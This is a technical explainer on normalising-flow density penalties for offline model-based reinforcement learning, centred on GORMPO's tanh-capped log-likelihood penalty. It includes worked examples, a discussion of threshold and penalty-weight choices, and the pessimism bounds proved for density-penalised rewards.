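# Normalising-flow density penalties for keeping reinforcement-learning agents near their training data

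## How agents trained on fixed data go wrong, and how a flow measures density

A density penalty reduces a reinforcement-learning agent's reward when the agent reaches a situation that is rare or absent in its training data. It suits agents that learn from a fixed record, such as hospital charts or driving logs, or inside a simulator that a neural network has learned from such a record. To set the penalty, a designer needs a number for how common each situation was in the data. The designer can get this number from a normalising flow, a neural network that turns complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution by reversible steps.

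### Learning without trying things out

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r(s, a), which is a single number, and moves to a next state s′. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

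r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

Many algorithms also train a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves this estimate towards a target, r + γQ(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state and action.

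Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records (s, a, r, s′), each giving a state, action, reward and next state, collected by another policy or a human operator. This avoids trial and error on patients or public roads, but it also means the agent cannot find out during training that a guess was wrong by acting on it, as an ordinary agent does. Maximising reward may require departing from the behaviour in the data, as Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, so the agent has to judge actions that are not in the records. The critic's estimates for these actions are extrapolations, and they feed back into its own training targets through the next action, a′. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, attribute the instability of ordinary algorithms on offline data to this feedback.

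Model-based reinforcement learning adds another network, the dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The policy then trains on rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions produced by running the policy inside the dynamics model. Model-free methods have no dynamics model. A dynamics model can learn from every recorded transition, even where rewards are sparse, and Yu and colleagues found that a model-based algorithm built for online use clearly beat a model-free one on two offline tasks. But offline training collects no new experience to correct the model where it is wrong.

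### A hopping robot in a learned simulator

The hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator, is a standard test. Its state consists of eleven numbers and its action of three motor torques, and it earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. If the dataset comes from a mediocre policy that hops with its body nearly vertical, it contains almost no states in which the robot leans far forward. The dynamics model still predicts a next state for any lean, but no training example has constrained that prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that the leaning robot glides along without falling, policy training will favour leaning because it raises the predicted return. In the real simulator, the robot falls over and the episode ends.

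This can happen even if the model's errors are not optimistic on average. Some errors overestimate a policy's return and others underestimate it, and optimisation selects the policies whose returns are overestimated. This is usually called model exploitation.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) showed this effect experimentally in *MOReL*. They recorded a million steps from a partly trained hopper policy with a return of about 1,000, fitted a dynamics model, and optimised a new policy inside it with no safeguard. Performance in the real environment improved at first, but could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. The same happened with two other simulated bodies. When they changed the learned simulator to end the rollout with a large penalty whenever the policy entered a poorly known region, training stayed stable and reached a return of about 3,640. The method without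 this safeguard still often matched the best model-free offline algorithms of the time. It fails as optimisation continues, and an offline learner cannot check real-world performance to decide when to stop.

Sparse data make the problem worse, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed 22% of the samples in a hopper dataset, all from one designated region. They then ran MBPO, a widely used model-based algorithm with no penalty for unfamiliar states, and it scored 4.8 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. They attributed the low score to compounding model error and mispredicted falls. Missing data probably don't fully explain it, because Kidambi and colleagues list a score of only 23.7 on the corresponding full dataset for MOPO, which does penalise uncertainty.

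Could a better dynamics model make exploitation impossible? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mostly discouraging answer. Under its definition, a learned model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π),

where J is expected return. In other words, the model ranks a worse policy above a better one. The paper proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that once the agent may choose among all policies (including those that change over time), a learned model either induces the same ranking as reality or reverses at least one pair. The exception is the empty case in which every policy scores the same. This is a result about existence. A reversal may be tiny, or may involve two policies that no training run would reach, and for a relaxed version of the definition the paper derives a planning horizon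 within which exploitation cannot occur. What the theorem does rule out is the hope that a small average prediction error settles the matter.

### Why the error grows along a rollout

A dynamics model predicts one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. Janner, Fu and colleagues showed the effect of this in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced MBPO. They recorded a 450-step hopping sequence in the real hopper simulator and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in the learned model. The predicted joint positions spread out over the sequence, and the regular up-and-down rhythm of hopping faded until it was unrecognisable.

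A short proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a deterministic environment. Let the model's one-step error be at most ε. Let L be a number such that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after the same action. If e_k is the gap between the imagined and the true state after k steps, the next gap has two sources: the new one-step error, and the old gap after the true dynamics have stretched it. So e_{k+1} ≤ ε + L·e_k, and since the rollout starts from a true state,

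e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is 0.1 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 50. With L = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If L is below 1, the dynamics pull nearby states together and the bound levels off, but this is not the case for a hopping robot near its tipping point.

The proof assumes that the rollouts it compares follow the same fixed sequence of actions. A policy instead chooses each action based on the state it sees, so when the imagined state drifts, the actions change too. The proof also assumes that the one-step error bound ε holds at every state the rollout visits. Offline, this assumption is the most likely to fail, because a small error carries the rollout to a less familiar state, where the one-step error is larger and carries it further from the data.

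The standard remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each from a recorded state. Janner and colleagues got their best hopper results with rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the predicted return closely tracked the real return, so the policy may not have exploited the model at all. But their agent kept collecting new data, which an offline agent cannot do.

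More recent work disputes that short rollouts are best. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) observe that the critic must still estimate the return after an H-step rollout ends, and that this estimate has weight γ^H. Short rollouts therefore depend heavily on a critic that tends to overestimate. They use no penalty, let rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps, and stop each one when several separately trained models disagree too much. Across 33 datasets, this performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new best results on seven. If that holds up, a rollout's length matters less than where it goes, and the practical problem is detecting when it has moved too far from the training data.

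### Estimating density

One such signal is probability density. Each record is a point x in a space of D dimensions. For the hopper, the next state and the action together give D = 14. The data distribution has a density p(x), which is higher where records are more concentrated. The region where p(x) is positive is called the support of the data, and points unlike the data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The density is unknown, so it has to be estimated from the records.

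Kernel density estimation is the classical method. It places a small bump, usually Gaussian, on each of the N recorded points and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ K_h(x − x_i)

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The method needs no training beyond choosing h, and it is often sufficient in two or three dimensions. In many dimensions the points lie far apart. Two random draws from a standard Gaussian are typically about 1.4 apart in one dimension and 5.3 apart in fourteen. Narrow bumps then leave gaps between neighbouring records, while wide ones blur the boundary that the estimate is supposed to find. Each query also requires a sum over the whole dataset, which Tumay and colleagues shorten by using only the nearest neighbours of x.

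A normalising flow is an invertible function f that maps each point x in the data space to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension. Both f and its inverse must be differentiable. Training adjusts f so that the transformed data look like draws from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian.

The formula for the density follows from counting probability, as Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain. Take a tiny region around x, with volume dx. The function f carries it to a tiny region around z, with volume dz. Both regions hold the same points, so they hold the same probability:

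p(x)·dx = p_Z(z)·dz

The ratio dz/dx is the factor by which f stretches or squeezes space near x. Calculus gives this factor as |det ∂f/∂x|, the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, which is the D × D matrix of partial derivatives of f. Divide by dx and take logarithms:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

This is the change-of-variables formula, and log p(x) is the log-likelihood of x. In one dimension, suppose the data form a bell curve half as wide as the standard Gaussian. Then f(x) = 2x maps the data to the standard Gaussian. At x = 0 the first term is −0.92. The second term is log 2 = 0.69, because the data are packed twice as tightly as the standard Gaussian, so log p(0) = −0.23.

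The log-likelihood a flow assigns depends on the data's units. Recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres lowers every log-likelihood by log 100, about 4.6. A log-likelihood of −20 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the values that the same flow gives to ordinary data.

To fit the flow, one adjusts its parameters θ to maximise the average log-likelihood of the records:

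maximise over θ: (1/N) Σ [ log p_Z(f_θ(x_i)) + log |det ∂f_θ/∂x_i| ]

The first term is largest when f sends every record to the centre of the Gaussian, so on its own it would collapse the whole dataset to a point. The second term prevents this because it falls without limit as f compresses the data. Together, the two terms spread the data over the Gaussian in the right proportions. With unlimited data, optimising this objective is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, from the true distribution to the model.

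### Coupling layers

For a general D × D matrix, the cost of the determinant grows roughly as D³, and training needs it for every record at every update. RealNVP, the architecture that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, introduced, avoids the cost by restricting the shape of f. It builds f from coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x_A and x_B, leaves the first alone, and rescales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

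y_A = x_A

y_B = x_B · exp(s(x_A)) + t(x_A)

Here s and t are neural networks, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. Now look at the Jacobian. Since y_A does not depend on x_B, the top-right block is zero. The top-left block is the identity, and the bottom-right block is diagonal with entries exp(s(x_A)). The bottom-left block, which holds the derivatives of s and t, can be as messy as it likes, because the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. So

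log |det ∂y/∂x| = the sum of the entries of s(x_A).

The layer has already computed those entries, and what would have been a matrix calculation becomes one addition per coordinate.

For a two-dimensional example, let x = (1, 2) and suppose the networks return s(1) = 0.5 and t(1) = −1. Then y = (1, 2·e^0.5 − 1) ≈ (1, 2.30), and the log-determinant is 0.5. If this were the only layer, the standard Gaussian would give y a log-density of about −4.98, so the log-likelihood of x would be about −4.98 + 0.5 = −4.48. Inverting the layer is just as easy, since (2.30 + 1)·e^(−0.5) ≈ 2 recovers the second coordinate. This doesn't require inverting s or t, because the layer leaves x_A unchanged and both can be computed from it again.

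Each coupling layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged, so RealNVP alternates which half changes from one layer to the next. The log-determinants of stacked layers add. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025) also put a learned linear mixing step after each coupling layer, factored so that its determinant is easy to compute.

Papamakarios and colleagues show that an invertible map can turn a simple base distribution into any well-behaved target whose density is positive everywhere. This does not guarantee that a finite stack of coupling layers will find that map from limited data. The positivity condition also fits offline datasets poorly, because they have regions with no data. A flow with a Gaussian base gives every point some positive density, so it can make the density in those regions very low but cannot mark them as strictly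 outside the support.

Continuous flows replace the stack of layers with gradual motion. A point z(ν) starts in the simple distribution at ν = 0 and reaches the data point x at ν = 1, with a neural network giving its velocity, dz/dν = f_θ(z, ν). This is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. The log-likelihood becomes log p₀(z(0)) − ∫ Tr(∂f_θ/∂z) dν, where p₀ is the starting density and the trace Tr, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures how fast space is expanding around the moving point. No triangular structure is necessary, so the velocity network can take any smooth form. However, a numerical solver must call the network many times for each query, and the solver's error makes the computed log-likelihood approximate.

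### Why exact likelihood appealed, and what density leaves out

A density penalty reduces the reward when log p(x) falls below a threshold, so log p(x) must be computed at every imagined step, often over millions of steps. Few kinds of generative model compute it directly. In Ghugare and Eysenbach's comparison, variational autoencoders give only a lower bound on the likelihood, generative adversarial networks give no likelihood, and energy-based models give the likelihood only up to an unknown constant. Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, can compute the likelihood by solving a differential equation. Another method takes less computation but gives only a bound, and evaluating that bound in full takes about 1,000 steps; Tumay and colleagues use a sample of 20 to 50 instead. A RealNVP flow computes log p(x) in one pass through the network.

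The flow's density is "exact" only in the sense that the flow computes it without approximation. It may still match the true density poorly, and even a perfect density can be a misleading guide to what is unfamiliar.

Density can reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks with more records, but it is not meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. A small experiment by Ni and colleagues separates the two. An agent chooses between two slot-machine arms, but the dataset covers only arm 0, which pays out at random half the time. Each payout from arm 0 is unpredictable, though its average is well known. When Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on this dataset, the models' predictions varied about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0. A density fitted to the same records would be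 high at arm 0 and close to zero at arm 1, which would reflect the missing data but not the randomness of arm 0's payouts.

Other measures of uncertainty do not always separate a lack of data from randomness in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic, estimated from ensemble disagreement. The original method of Yu and colleagues used the learned model's predicted variance, which in a probabilistic network also includes the environment's noise. Such a penalty can push an agent away from a well-recorded action just because its outcome is random.

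Density has the opposite weakness because it measures how many records are nearby but not how well the dynamics model predicts. A model can be accurate in a region with few records if the physics is smooth, and wrong in a region with many if a foot strikes the ground there. The two-armed example also shows that caution can reduce reward. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent of Ni and colleagues always chose arm 0, even in the tests where arm 1 gave a higher reward.

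## How a flow's log-likelihood becomes a reward penalty

GORMPO, the algorithm that Tumay and colleagues tested on the thinned-out hopper data, turns the log-likelihood from a fitted density model into a deduction from the reward. It borrows its outline from the MOPO method of Yu and colleagues, which replaces the reward r with

r̃ = r − λu

Here u is a number that should be large where the dynamics model is unreliable, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of u costs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the generic form of an uncertainty-penalised reward. MOPO uses an estimate of the model's error for u. GORMPO uses the density at the visited point x:

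u = tanh(max(τ − log p(x), 0))

The shortfall τ − log p(x) is the amount by which the log-likelihood lies below the threshold τ. Taking the maximum with 0 makes the penalty zero wherever the log-likelihood is at least τ. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, roughly equals its input when the input is small and approaches 1 when it is large, so the penalty λu lies between 0 and λ.

### One imagined step

Before policy training starts, the designer fits a dynamics model, a reward model and a density model to the records, and then freezes the density model. Without the freeze, a flow that went on learning from rollouts would assign rising density to imagined states, and the penalty would fade exactly where it is needed. Policy training then repeats these steps:

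1. Take a state s, either from the records or from the previous imagined step, and draw an action a from the current policy.
2. Draw a next state ŝ′ and a reward r̂ from the learned models.
3. Join ŝ′ and a into one vector x, pass it through the flow and compute log p(x).
4. Compute u and store (s, a, r̂ − λu, ŝ′) in a buffer of imagined transitions.
5. Update the critic and the policy on batches that mix this buffer with the records.

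With the standard settings, the algorithm runs 10,000 rollouts of 5 steps each after every 1,000 updates. A benchmark run of a million updates therefore requires about 50 million queries to the density model. Only 5% of each batch comes from the recorded data, which keeps its original rewards, so the policy learns mostly from penalised rewards.

The flow influences the policy only through the stored rewards, so the density model and the base algorithm are both easy to swap. Tumay and colleagues tried five density models and two base algorithms, MBPO and MOBILE. MOBILE lowers the critic's training targets where several dynamics models disagree.

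GORMPO penalises a rollout that leaves the training data but lets it continue, so the agent can return after a step or two. The method of Kidambi and colleagues instead ends the rollout at the first unknown state-action pair.

### The flow and its running time

The RealNVP version uses six coupling layers. Each layer's networks have two hidden layers of 256 units, and a tanh on the scale output limits how far one layer can stretch a coordinate. Training runs for up to 100 passes through the data in batches of 256, and stops early if the fit hasn't improved for 15 passes.

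The flow's input has 14 dimensions for the hopper and 23 for two other simulated robots, the halfcheetah and the walker2d. It has 73 for a hospital task, where the state is twelve measurements at six points in time and the action is one pump setting. These inputs are small for generative modelling, where a flow for even a tiny colour image handles thousands of dimensions.

A GORMPO run on the full halfcheetah dataset took 614 minutes on average with RealNVP, 574 with a neural ODE, 478 with a variational autoencoder, 439 with kernel density estimation and 380 with a diffusion model. RealNVP was the slowest even though it needs only one pass per query. However, its times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 170 minutes, and Tumay and colleagues used two types of graphics processor, so the ranking may reflect the hardware more than the density models. The times do suggest that density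 queries don't take up most of the training time.

### Which density to score

The simplest choice for x is the state alone. Lantz, Schieder and Tokic (2025) used it in *Data-Density guided Reinforcement Learning* for a pendulum swing-up and balancing task. They left a band of angles on one side out of the training data, fitted a kernel density estimate to the pendulum's position, and subtracted a fixed penalty wherever the density fell below 0.025. This works when the data are missing a region of states, but it would miss an unusual action in a common state, such as full torque on all three motors of an upright hopper.

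The density of the state-action pair, p(s, a), covers that case. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used it in CORMPO, the predecessor of GORMPO. The pair (s, a) is also the dynamics model's input, so a low density means the model had few training examples near the point where it must predict.

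GORMPO scores the next state together with the action, p(s′, a). This density reflects where a step lands, so it can flag a step from familiar states into a sparse region. But it does not account for where the step began, as Tumay and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts that some ordinary torque snaps a badly leaning hopper upright in a single step. The data contain many upright states reached with that torque, so the density is high and the impossible recovery goes unpenalised. The lean should have drawn a penalty one step earlier, when it was the predicted next state, but the agent may gain more reward from the false recovery than it loses to that penalty.

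In a noisy environment, scoring the next state can also penalise a well-recorded action, because ŝ′ is a random draw and a rare outcome can fall below the threshold. The penalty then partly reflects the environment's randomness, when it is supposed to reflect only missing data. The density of (s, a) avoids this because it does not depend on the outcome.

The conditional density p(s′ | s, a) may look like the natural choice for judging a predicted transition, but it leaves out coverage. The joint density of a transition is a product:

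p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) · p(s′ | s, a)

The first factor measures how common the situation was in the data. The second measures how likely the outcome was, given the situation, and it can be very high even for a situation that occurred only once. In a rollout, the model also samples the next state from its own estimate of the second factor, so that state would nearly always look likely.

A related penalty performed poorly in experiments. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well different penalties rank a dynamics model's true errors. The related penalty was the variance, across an ensemble of models, of a sampled next state's conditional log-likelihood. On data from unfamiliar policies, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.13 for the halfcheetah and 0.36 for the hopper, compared with 0.82 and 0.79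 for the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. Lu and colleagues blame the sensitivity of likelihood statistics. Because this penalty measures disagreement about a likelihood rather than the likelihood itself, the result is only indirect evidence against a conditional density penalty.

A flow over the whole transition would detect the hopper that snaps upright, because that combination of states never occurs in the data. Cho, How and Sun (2024) fit such a flow to (s, a, s′, r) in *Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL*. They use its density to detect wrong predictions but do not penalise the reward, so that the agent can look for better behaviour outside the data. For the hopper, this flow would need 26 dimensions instead of 14.

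### Where the penalty begins

GORMPO sets a separate threshold τ for each density model, at the 1st percentile of the log-likelihoods the model assigns to validation records held back from fitting. A flow can overfit its training points and assign them unusually high densities, and a threshold based on those densities would then be too strict for new data.

Setting τ at a percentile also makes the shortfall independent of units, because a change of units shifts τ and every log-likelihood by the same amount.

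A 1st-percentile threshold classifies 1% of ordinary data as low-density. CORMPO used nominally much stricter thresholds, the 20th percentile for synthetic data and the 35th for real patient records, where the training and validation sets had different distributions. At the 35th percentile, more than a third of the real validation records count as low-density.

The two thresholds do different jobs, however. CORMPO has no maximum and no tanh in its formula. Its penalty is λ(τ − log p), which turns into a bonus wherever the density is above the threshold. Written out, the reward is

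r̃ = r − λτ + λ log p(s, a)

The threshold now only shifts every imagined reward by the same amount. When all episodes are equally long, this shift hardly affects which policy is best, though it still has some effect because the recorded transitions in each batch lack it. The penalty acts mainly through the term λ log p, which pulls the agent towards the densest part of the data even from places that the data cover well.

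GORMPO drops the bonus, so above τ the agent can pursue the task reward freely. But the position of τ now matters a great deal, which Tumay and colleagues name as a key limitation. A skewed distribution can shift the percentile used to set τ. For instance, if 2% of the records were sensor faults with extremely low density, the 1st percentile would fall among the faults, and an agent could move far from normal data without any penalty.

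### Why the penalty levels off

Subtracting log p from τ sets the zero point of the scale but not its spread, which differs enormously between density models. Tumay and colleagues report the average negative log-likelihood of test data (lower values mean a better fit). On the sparse hopper dataset, it was 0.4 for kernel density estimation, 258 for RealNVP and 355,134 for the diffusion model. The diffusion figure comes from a rough bound, not an exact likelihood. RealNVP's average also varied between datasets and was −21 on walker2d.

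A penalty proportional to the shortfall would vary over the same scales. With λ = 0.05, a shortfall of 10 subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and a shortfall of 10,000 subtracts 500. By comparison, a good hopper policy receives about 3.6 per step, for a return of about 3,600 over 1,000 steps. No single λ could work for both shortfalls, so a designer would have to retune it for each combination of density model and dataset. Within a single run, a few rewards of −500 can also dominate the critic's training error.

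With tanh, the designer can choose λ on the scale of the task reward. Tumay and colleagues tested the choice of tanh on the hospital task by replacing it with a linear penalty. The tanh version did much better on both reward and a score for lowering pump support while the patient is stable. The comparison used only one dataset, and a linear penalty might do as well if the shortfall were carefully rescaled.

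Results from the earlier algorithm, CORMPO, support this. Its linear penalty worked with kernel density estimation at weights between 0.005 and 0.08, but when Tumay and colleagues used RealNVP instead on the patient records, the reward fell from 0.687 to 0.516. A mismatch of scale is a plausible cause, because RealNVP's log-likelihoods had a wider range than those from kernel density estimation across the GORMPO datasets. The CORMPO paper concludes only that the method needs further calibration for different density models.

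*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the penalty steeper as the agent moves away. It uses an out-of-distribution score U that is about zero in dense regions, and subtracts

λ_base · (2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) · U

for positive U. The factor in brackets rises from 0.5 near the data to 2 far away. At U = 1 the penalty is 1.25 λ_base, and at U = 4 it is 6.8 λ_base. A distant agent always gains by moving closer, but the method depends on a score U with a sensible scale, which is what raw log-likelihoods lack.

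### A worked example

Suppose the data are one-dimensional and normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. A perfect flow would be f(x) = 2(x − 2), which maps them to a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives

log p(x) = −0.919 − 2(x − 2)² + 0.693 = −0.226 − 2(x − 2)²

In a normal distribution, 1% of the data lie more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, which here means below 0.71 or above 3.29. The log-likelihood at both points is about −3.54, so τ takes that value. The table compares GORMPO's penalty with a linear one, both at λ = 0.8.

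| x | log p(x) | Shortfall | tanh penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.4 | −4.15 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 4 | −8.23 | 4.68 | 0.80 | 3.75 |
| 6 | −32.23 | 28.68 | 0.80 | 22.9 |

The point x = 3 is two standard deviations from the mean and receives no penalty. At x = 3.4, just beyond the threshold, the two penalties are nearly equal. The tanh penalty has reached its maximum by x = 4, so it is no larger at x = 6.

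### No direction back

An agent that moves from x = 6 to x = 5 covers more than a third of the distance back to the threshold at 3.29. The linear penalty falls by 11.2, but the tanh penalty stays at 0.80 to more than ten decimal places. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once the shortfall exceeds about 9. Beyond that point, steps towards and away from the data receive the same penalty, so the agent gets no local signal about which way to return.

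In practice, GORMPO's penalty is nearly constant beyond the threshold, because it varies only within a narrow zone. The penalty reaches 99% of its ceiling at a shortfall of 2.65, which in the example lies at x = 3.73, less than one standard deviation beyond the threshold. The zone shrinks with more dimensions, and for standard Gaussian data it is about 0.47 standard deviations wide in 14 dimensions and 0.26 in 73.

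The critic can partly compensate for saturation because it estimates long-run return. With λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty adds up to 80 if the agent stays outside forever, but only about 3.9 if it returns after five penalised steps. A critic that has learned this difference will assign higher values to actions that lead back. But it has to learn the difference from rollouts that happen to return, and GORMPO's rollouts last only about five steps. Short rollouts from recorded states also limit how far the agent strays, so saturation should do the most harm where a single bad prediction carries the agent all the way across the graded zone.

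A penalty capped at λ per step won't deter the agent from leaving the data if the dynamics model wrongly predicts more than λ in extra reward per step outside it. Lantz and colleagues tested fixed penalties on a pendulum that could swing up on either side, with only one side leading through a gap in the data. With a penalty of 2 per step, 41% of the swing-ups went through the gap, compared with 36% at 10 and 15% at 30. The worst possible reward for an ordinary step in this task is −16.27, so even a penalty nearly twice that size did not keep the agent out completely after 150,000 training steps. Lantz and colleagues suggest more training, a penalty that varies with density, or ending the episode at the boundary.

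Saturation can affect a whole training run. On the hopper, the diffusion model's log-likelihoods were so low that tanh stayed near 1 almost throughout. This variant still got the best score of the MBPO-based versions on that dataset, and Tumay and colleagues suggest that its pessimism kept the policy close to the data. This explanation is doubtful because a nearly constant penalty barely distinguishes familiar states from unfamiliar ones, and with the λ of 0.05 used here, the penalty was only about 1.4% of a good hopper policy's reward per step. Chance is a simpler explanation, since scores were low for all versions and varied widely across three training runs.

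The opposite happened in the hospital task. The penalties from the diffusion model and the variational autoencoder stayed at 0 for all 200,000 training steps, so neither model helped keep the agent near its training data.

### Choosing the weight

In the theory behind GORMPO, λ equals γ·c·C, where c is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ and C is a constant that links low density to model error. Nobody knows C for a real task, so Tumay and colleagues chose λ by training one policy at each of six values and comparing the policies over 100 episodes in the environment itself. For the MBPO-based version with RealNVP, the best λ was 0.8 on all three robot tasks and 0.2 on the hospital task. On the hopper task alone, the best values for the five density models ranged from 0.05 to 0.8.

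Tuning λ this way fits poorly with the purpose of offline learning, because a hundred halfcheetah episodes take 100,000 steps in the real environment, which an offline agent is not supposed to have access to. Tumay and colleagues defend the procedure by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Importance sampling, which reweights recorded outcomes to estimate the return of a new policy, becomes very noisy where data are sparse, and those are the regions the penalty is meant for. Fitting a critic to the records means extrapolating into the same regions. They also gave two competing methods the same tuning budget, so the comparison with those is fair. However, a user without a simulator could not tune λ this way, so they may not be able to reach the same absolute scores.

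For the hospital task, the "online" environment was a model learned from patient records. The same model scored the final policies, so λ was partly fitted to the final evaluation.

This matters more when the results are sensitive to λ. Tumay and colleagues found GORMPO largely insensitive to it, in a check that averaged two training runs per setting. Other penalties have been more sensitive. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a test on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, with a penalty based on ensemble disagreement. At λ = 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the learned model by exploiting its errors. At 2.0 or above, the policy became too cautious to learn much. A value of 1.0 worked well. The usable range therefore spanned less than a factor of four, and reward in the learned model could not be used to find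 it because the exploiting policies scored high there.

The best λ also depends on the length of the rollouts. Lu and colleagues found that much longer rollouts combined with larger penalties usually improved performance, and that tuning such settings together gave very different values from those picked by hand in earlier work. GORMPO's λ values come from rollouts of mostly three to five steps, a length that Tumay and colleagues chose separately to keep the critic's estimates stable. Longer rollouts would probably require a new search for λ.

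## What has been proved about density-penalised rewards

The formula λ = γ·c·C comes from a proof that a density penalty can make a learned simulator pessimistic. Under the proof's assumptions, a policy's penalised return in the simulator, minus a correction for several errors, is a lower bound on its real return. The proof extends an older guarantee for MOPO. In their experiments, Tumay and colleagues tuned λ instead of using the formula.

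### The gap between simulated and real return

Yu and colleagues compared a policy's return in the model, J_model(π), with its real return, J_true(π), by switching from one to the other partway through an episode. Let W_j be the expected return when the model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates the rest. Then W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the model return as j grows. W_j and W_{j+1} differ only in whether the model or reality produces the state after step j. The effect of that one substitution is

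G(s, a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the return the policy would really get from s′ onwards. Adding up the substitutions gives

J_model(π) − J_true(π) = Σ_j γ^(j+1) E[G(s_j, a_j)]

The states in this sum come from rollouts in the model, which an offline learner can generate freely. V is unknown, however, so Yu and colleagues bounded G instead of computing it. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, no value is larger than c = r_max/(1 − γ), and so

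|G(s, a)| ≤ c·d(s, a)

Here d(s, a) measures how far the predicted distribution of next states is from the real one. It is the most that the average of any function with values between −1 and 1 can differ between the two distributions. It equals 0 if the distributions match and 2 if they don't overlap.

For example, suppose a leaning hopper recovers with probability 0.1 in reality but 0.3 in the model, and its value is 100 if it recovers and 0 if it falls. Then G is 20. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and d is 0.4, so the bound is 40, twice the actual effect.

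Now subtract λu(s, a) from every reward, with λ = γc and a u(s, a) that is at least d(s, a) everywhere. Each step's penalty then covers the most that the model's error at that step could add to the return. If J_pen is the penalised return in the model,

J_true(π) ≥ J_pen(π) for every policy π.

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. Yu and colleagues proved that, for every π,

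J_true(π̂) ≥ J_true(π) − 2λU(π)

The factor of 2 appears because the penalty subtracts λU(π) from π's return in the model, and the model may also underestimate π's true return by up to the same amount. If π is the policy that collected the data, U(π) should be small, because the model should be accurate where that policy went. The trained policy should therefore do at least about as well as the policy that collected the data.

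All of this requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error. Two surveys, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), state this condition with the guarantee, and Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof for their practical estimate of u. When they used the model's measured prediction error as the penalty instead, the average return rose from 6,406 to 6,984 on one halfcheetah dataset and fell from 4,017 to 3,819 on a jumping task, so their estimate performed about as well as the measured error on these two tasks.

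### Density in place of model error

GORMPO's theory replaces the bound on model error with a bound based on density. Let p be the true density of the data, p_θ the fitted one, and u and û the tanh penalties computed from each. Tumay and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Bounded rewards: |r(s, a)| ≤ r_max for every state and action.
- Model error: d(s, a) ≤ C·E[u(s′, a)] + ε_approx, where the average is over the next states s′ that the model predicts. C links low density to model error, and ε_approx is the error that remains where density is high.
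- Density error: |log p_θ(s′, a) − log p(s′, a)| ≤ ε_density for every next state and action.
- Reward error: |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ ε_reward for every state and action, where r̂ is the learned reward.

With λ = γcC, the conservative value bound holds for every policy π:

J_true(π) ≥ J_pen(π) − (γc·ε_approx + λ·ε_density + ε_reward)/(1 − γ)

The second theorem, on the optimality gap, compares the trained policy π̂ with other policies. For any δ ≥ 0, and any policy π with U(π) ≤ δ + ε_density/(1 − γ),

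J_true(π̂) ≥ J_true(π) − 2λδ − (4λ·ε_density + 2γc·ε_approx + 2ε_reward)/(1 − γ)

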